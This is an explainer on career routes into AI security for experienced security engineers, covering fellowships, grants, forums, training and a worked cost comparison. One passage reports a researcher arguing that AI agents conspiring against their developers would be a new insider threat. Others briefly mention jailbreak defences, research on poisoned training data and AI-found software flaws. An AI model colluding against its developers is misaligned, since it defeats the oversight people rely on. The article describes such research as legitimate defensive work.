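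The stipend is $1,000 to $2,000 per milestone, but the notices don't say how many milestones there are. If there were four at $1,500 each, a fellow would earn $6,000, or about $44 an hour working 8 hours a week and $12 an hour working 30. This is well below an experienced engineer's normal pay, so an engineer would have to want the project and the contacts.

Heron moved the deadline from 27 December 2025 to 3 January 2026. No later round or results from the first fellows seem to be public. 80,000 Hours still recommends the fellowship in its 2026 guide, so an interested engineer could ask Heron whether it plans another round.

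### Anthropic's security fellows

Anthropic pays its fellows much more and requires them to work full-time. In an advertisement with a January 2026 deadline, it offered security fellows a stipend of $3,850 per 40-hour week for four months (roughly $65,000 in total), plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic's corporate security engineers earn at least $107,000 in four months.

Candidates send an application and references, then take technical tests, have interviews and discuss research. They must be fluent in Python. Experience in penetration testing or reporting software vulnerabilities helps, but Anthropic doesn't require a background in machine learning. Fellows work in shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely from the United States, Britain or Canada. They must already have the right to work in one of those countries, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows.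 It does sponsor them for many permanent staff, so an engineer from elsewhere may find it easier to apply for a job than for the fellowship.

Anthropic says it wants AI Security Fellows to speed up the defensive use of AI to secure code and infrastructure. That is closer to general cyber defence than to guarding a frontier developer, so the title could mislead someone who wants to protect model weights. In one project, fellows built AI agents that found flaws in blockchain contracts that thieves could have used to take $4.6 million. Another fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic made it part of its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse.

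Fellows also work mainly with open models and public APIs, so they probably learn little about how Anthropic stores checkpoints or limits outgoing data, which a platform security engineer would need to know in the first month.

Anthropic has published more about its fellowship's results than the other programmes have. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, across all its research areas. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. The earlier advertisement gave higher figures of over 80% for producing papers and over 40% for receiving a job offer.

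The fall may mean little, because some people turn down offers and recent fellows have had less time to publish. Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for security fellows. It is also unclear how many of the fellows it hired needed the fellowship, since anyone good enough to win a place might have got a job there anyway. Even so, Anthropic hires more than a third of fellows, which makes the programme a serious route into the company for someone who wants to do research.

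The security track is still running. In September, the University of Southern California's engineering school listed it among the tracks starting in January 2027 (USC Viterbi, 2026). Applications for that start were due by 18 October, but Anthropic accepts applications for later cohorts on a rolling basis.

At least one mentor in the MATS programme, University of Illinois computer science professor Daniel Kang, asks people with several years of cybersecurity experience to get in touch directly (MATS, *Daniel Kang*). Kang builds tests of how well AI agents can find and exploit real software flaws. Like Anthropic's track, this is research on what AI can do to other systems.

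A research fellowship can help someone who wants an engineering job. A person who has spent ten years at a bank or an intelligence agency often can't show employers any of that work, and a tool published during the fellowship would give an interviewer code to discuss. But a fellow gets little practice at persuading researchers to accept a security restriction, or at patching a cluster without ruining a training run. Someone who already has that practice from a cloud company has less reason to spend four months on a paper.

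### What a career grant pays for

Coefficient Giving has a broader scheme, *Career development and transition funding*, which pays people to prepare for a new career in whatever way suits them, including degrees, unpaid internships, certificates, online courses and independent study. People in any country and at any career stage can apply if they want to reduce global catastrophic risks, chiefly those from AI and engineered pandemics.

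The application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and answers to a few questions. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks and sometimes holds a brief interview. It wants applicants to have thought critically about how their plan would lead to useful work, but accepts that the plan may fail.

Coefficient Giving wants to fund people who couldn't find enough support elsewhere, so it may turn down a good candidate who has an equivalent offer. Grantees have to report any other income during the grant period, and Coefficient Giving may then change the grant amount. An engineer who hopes to combine a grant with consulting work or a paid fellowship should include that income in the budget from the start.

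Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a standard grant amount. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it reported recommending $6,725,013 in these grants for 2022 to 2024. That averages about $2.2 million a year across all the careers the scheme covers, roughly the combined annual pay of seven corporate security engineers at Anthropic.

Security is a small part of the scheme's description. One of its nine examples of a suitable applicant is a software engineer moving into security who spends three months studying for information security certificates. None is an experienced security engineer learning about AI, but Chaver does invite such engineers to apply if they want to contribute and don't yet have a project or job in mind.

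Of the four past recipients that Coefficient Giving profiles, Alexandra Souly, who worked on cloud automation at Microsoft, had the background closest to a security professional's. The grant let Souly resign and take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. Souly then interned at Berkeley, joined the UK AI Security Institute, and later led the 2025 study of poisoned training data.

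Souly's career shows that a cloud engineer can reach the part of the field that needs the most machine learning, but the move took a degree and an internship, and it led to research. The other three recipients profiled went into biosecurity, data science and law. A funder naturally picks its successes for such profiles, so these four good outcomes don't show how often a grant leads to a job.

The scheme remains open until further notice. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began reviewing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI courses and its own career grants. The arrangement was meant to last several weeks, and Coefficient Giving kept the final say on applications.

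80,000 Hours mentions Coefficient Giving's Navigators Incubator, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures as possible backers for founders of a new security company or nonprofit. Chaver finds that there is often no organisation able to build the technology, so an engineer with management experience might do more good by starting one than by joining a developer, but would take a much larger risk.

### What people get from a forum

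The AI Security Forum holds one-day meetings for people who work on securing powerful models. Its advisers, listed on AI Security Forum's *About*, include Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton and Vijay Bolina, who used to hold the same post at Google DeepMind. Two of the meetings took place beside large security events, so professionals who were already in town needed only one more day:

| Place and date | Size | Main audience |
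| --- | --- | --- |
| Las Vegas, 7 August 2025, beside the hacking conference DEF CON | About 200 | Engineers, researchers and policymakers |
| Tel Aviv, 10 December 2025, during CyberWeek | About 200 | People interested in securing AI systems, including Israeli start-ups and academics |
| Washington, 18 June 2026 | About 150 the year before | Security engineers, officials and national security staff |

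Newcomers at the AI Security Forum in Las Vegas could hear several talks on what employers worry about. Clinton described how Anthropic had reached ASL-3. Jacob Lagerros, who runs the security start-up Ulyssean, mapped ways to attack one of the world's largest AI data centres using only public material, such as satellite pictures, amateur drone films and diagrams from utility companies. Someone who has guarded power stations or government buildings would have followed that talk easily. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, argued that AI agents conspiring against their developers would be a new kind of insider threat.

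Heron helped to run the AI Security Forum meeting in Tel Aviv, where the speakers included Chaver and Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre for AI and security. Attendance in Washington was by invitation, and people could apply for one. The AI Security Forum says its 2025 Washington meeting drew staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Nvidia and several government departments. The meeting included a workshop on securing model weights.

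These events are good places to meet the few people who do this work. 80,000 Hours says word of a capable newcomer spreads quickly because the field is small and closely connected. But the organisers seem to have published only who attended and who spoke, not who changed jobs afterwards. Heron, the forum, the bootcamp and Coefficient Giving share staff and speakers or recommend one another, so a recommendation from one of them adds little independent evidence about the others.

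A hackathon in January 2026 had a more direct link to jobs. According to a notice on Meetup, successful participants could get faster interviews with Lucid Computing, a start-up that works on verifying what AI chips are doing. Its vacancies in San Francisco included a hardware security engineer and a network security engineer. Whether anyone got a job this way isn't public, but an engineer who solved a hardware verification problem over a weekend would have had relevant work to show employers.

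Meetings about the use of AI for hacking and defence can attract far larger crowds. wkandek (2026) reports that [un]prompted, a conference in San Francisco in March 2026, had more than 700 people attending in person and another 1,500 online. In a talk there, Nicholas Carlini, a mentor for Anthropic's security fellows, described using Claude to find 22 flaws in the Linux kernel. A security professional could learn a lot at the conference about what attackers will soon be able to do, but the Linux talk was not specific to protecting AI developers and would be equally useful to a hospital.

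### Training for everyone else

Training programmes differ in purpose in the same way. Women in CyberSecurity (WiCyS, 2026), a professional body, launched an AI Security Accelerator in February for mid-career professionals in Maryland. It teaches them to protect AI systems in places such as hospitals, banks and government offices. The state government funds it through a labour department grant programme.

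Participants in the accelerator take courses from the SANS Institute, a large security training company, and can earn several of its certificates. They also get a mentor, career advice, instruction in regulation, and a place at a conference where they can meet employers. The accelerator is open to members who are unemployed, underemployed, or looking for a better job. It is more practical than a research fellowship for someone who needs work soon.

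The accelerator is less useful for getting a job at an AI developer. A certificate reassures employers that can't judge the skill themselves, but Anthropic's job advertisement for corporate security lists experience and abilities rather than certificates. Knowledge of regulation would help an auditor at a developer more than it would help an engineer protecting a training cluster. A person could reasonably use the accelerator to get a first job securing AI at a bank, then apply to a developer a few years later.

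WiCyS justifies the scheme partly by citing a shortage of nearly 500,000 security professionals in the United States. Even if that estimate is too high, it is thousands of times larger than the groups Chaver counted. An ordinary training company will naturally write its courses for the bigger market.

### Language, budgets and unclear routes

The founder of Mileva Security Labs, who previously worked for Australia's cyber intelligence agency, thinks this market is much of the reason so few security professionals work on frontier AI. The founder believes most professionals would care about the dangers of advanced AI if somebody described them in familiar terms, but that several obstacles prevent this.

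AI safety researchers talk about alignment and loss of control, while security staff talk about threat models and risk registers. After a decade of sales pitches for supposedly revolutionary AI products, many security staff also distrust new claims. They look for news on security blogs and at local security conferences, where catastrophic risk seldom comes up.

Money is another obstacle, because employers usually decide which courses their staff may take. A company will pay for training that helps it satisfy a regulator, but has little reason to prepare an employee for a job at Anthropic. Mileva's founder therefore advertises its course as help with compliance and employability, then has participants build a machine learning model and attack it. The founder says sceptical participants tend to finish the course alarmed about AI, but they had chosen to take it, so other professionals might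 react differently.

Other evidence supports parts of this argument. 80,000 Hours makes the reverse complaint that leaders in AI safety often lack practical security experience, and that some don't realise their ideas repeat existing security work. One would expect this mutual ignorance if the two groups read different things. The Maryland accelerator fits the point about money, since the state pays for skills that many local employers need.

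The claim that routes are unclear applies mainly to work outside the developers, where an engineer may have to find a small nonprofit or start one. 80,000 Hours warns that people at such organisations often get little supervision and may build things that nobody uses. The route into the developers is fairly clear. Anthropic advertises its security jobs publicly, describes them in terms that any cloud or hardware engineer would understand, and offers high salaries.

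Employers' training budgets also matter less to someone who can apply without further training. If 80,000 Hours is right that many experienced people are ready now, telling them so at the conferences they already attend may be the cheapest way to recruit more of them.

### A cloud engineer with four options

Take an engineer who has spent eight years securing Kubernetes clusters at a large cloud company, earns $220,000 a year and knows almost no machine learning. The engineer wants to protect training infrastructure and is considering a direct application, a week's course, Heron's fellowship or a grant. These are rough costs, assuming 17 weeks for the fellowship and three months for the grant:

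| Option | Time | Money | What it leaves undone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct application | Perhaps 30 hours, including interviews | Almost nothing | A rejection may come without a reason |
| A week's course | One week, plus preparation | Up to $4,200 in lost pay, plus any fees and travel | Little practice at any one task |
| Heron's fellowship | 170 hours, at 10 a week | A small stipend, and the engineer keeps the job | Ends in research, with no promised job |
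| Career grant | Three months off, after about six weeks' wait | $55,000 in lost pay, of which the grant may cover some or all | No employer or team unless the engineer finds one |

The engineer should apply first. Eight years of experience is enough for Anthropic's AI platform security post, which pays at least $300,000. If the engineer could get that job now, preparing for four months first would cost about $27,000 in extra salary. If not, applying will have taken a few evenings. The engineer can start the exercises with a small open model in the same month, since an interviewer may well ask how a training job works.

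The engineer can learn little from one rejection, but may see a pattern after three or four, ideally including an interview. If interviewers keep asking about checkpoints and distributed training, the engineer should study those topics, through a course if a suitable one is running. If no application leads to an interview, the problem may be the CV or the choice of job, so a call with an adviser at Heron or 80,000 Hours is a better next step than a course.

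Heron's fellowship would make more sense if the engineer became interested in an unsolved problem, such as how to verify what a data centre is running. Few employers have a standard job for that, and a published prototype would show that the engineer can work without clear instructions. Someone who can't spare even eight hours a week alongside a demanding job could use a grant to fund the time. A grant also suits a bigger change, such as Souly's move from cloud automation to research on poisoned data.

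Anthropic's fellowship is a fifth possibility. Its stipend is about $6,500 less than the engineer would earn over the same 17 weeks, but the engineer would have to resign or get a long leave of absence. Anthropic reports that more than a third of fellows get a job there, so most probably have to look elsewhere afterwards. That risk is reasonable for someone who wants to do research, but not for an engineer who could apply for the platform job directly.

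Before starting a part-time fellowship, the engineer should also read their employment contract. Many companies restrict outside work in their own field, and some claim ownership of code that employees write in their spare time. A cloud company that builds AI products might object to both the project and the publication. Asking for written permission could delay the start by a few weeks, but not asking could look bad when the engineer later applies for a job guarding trade secrets.
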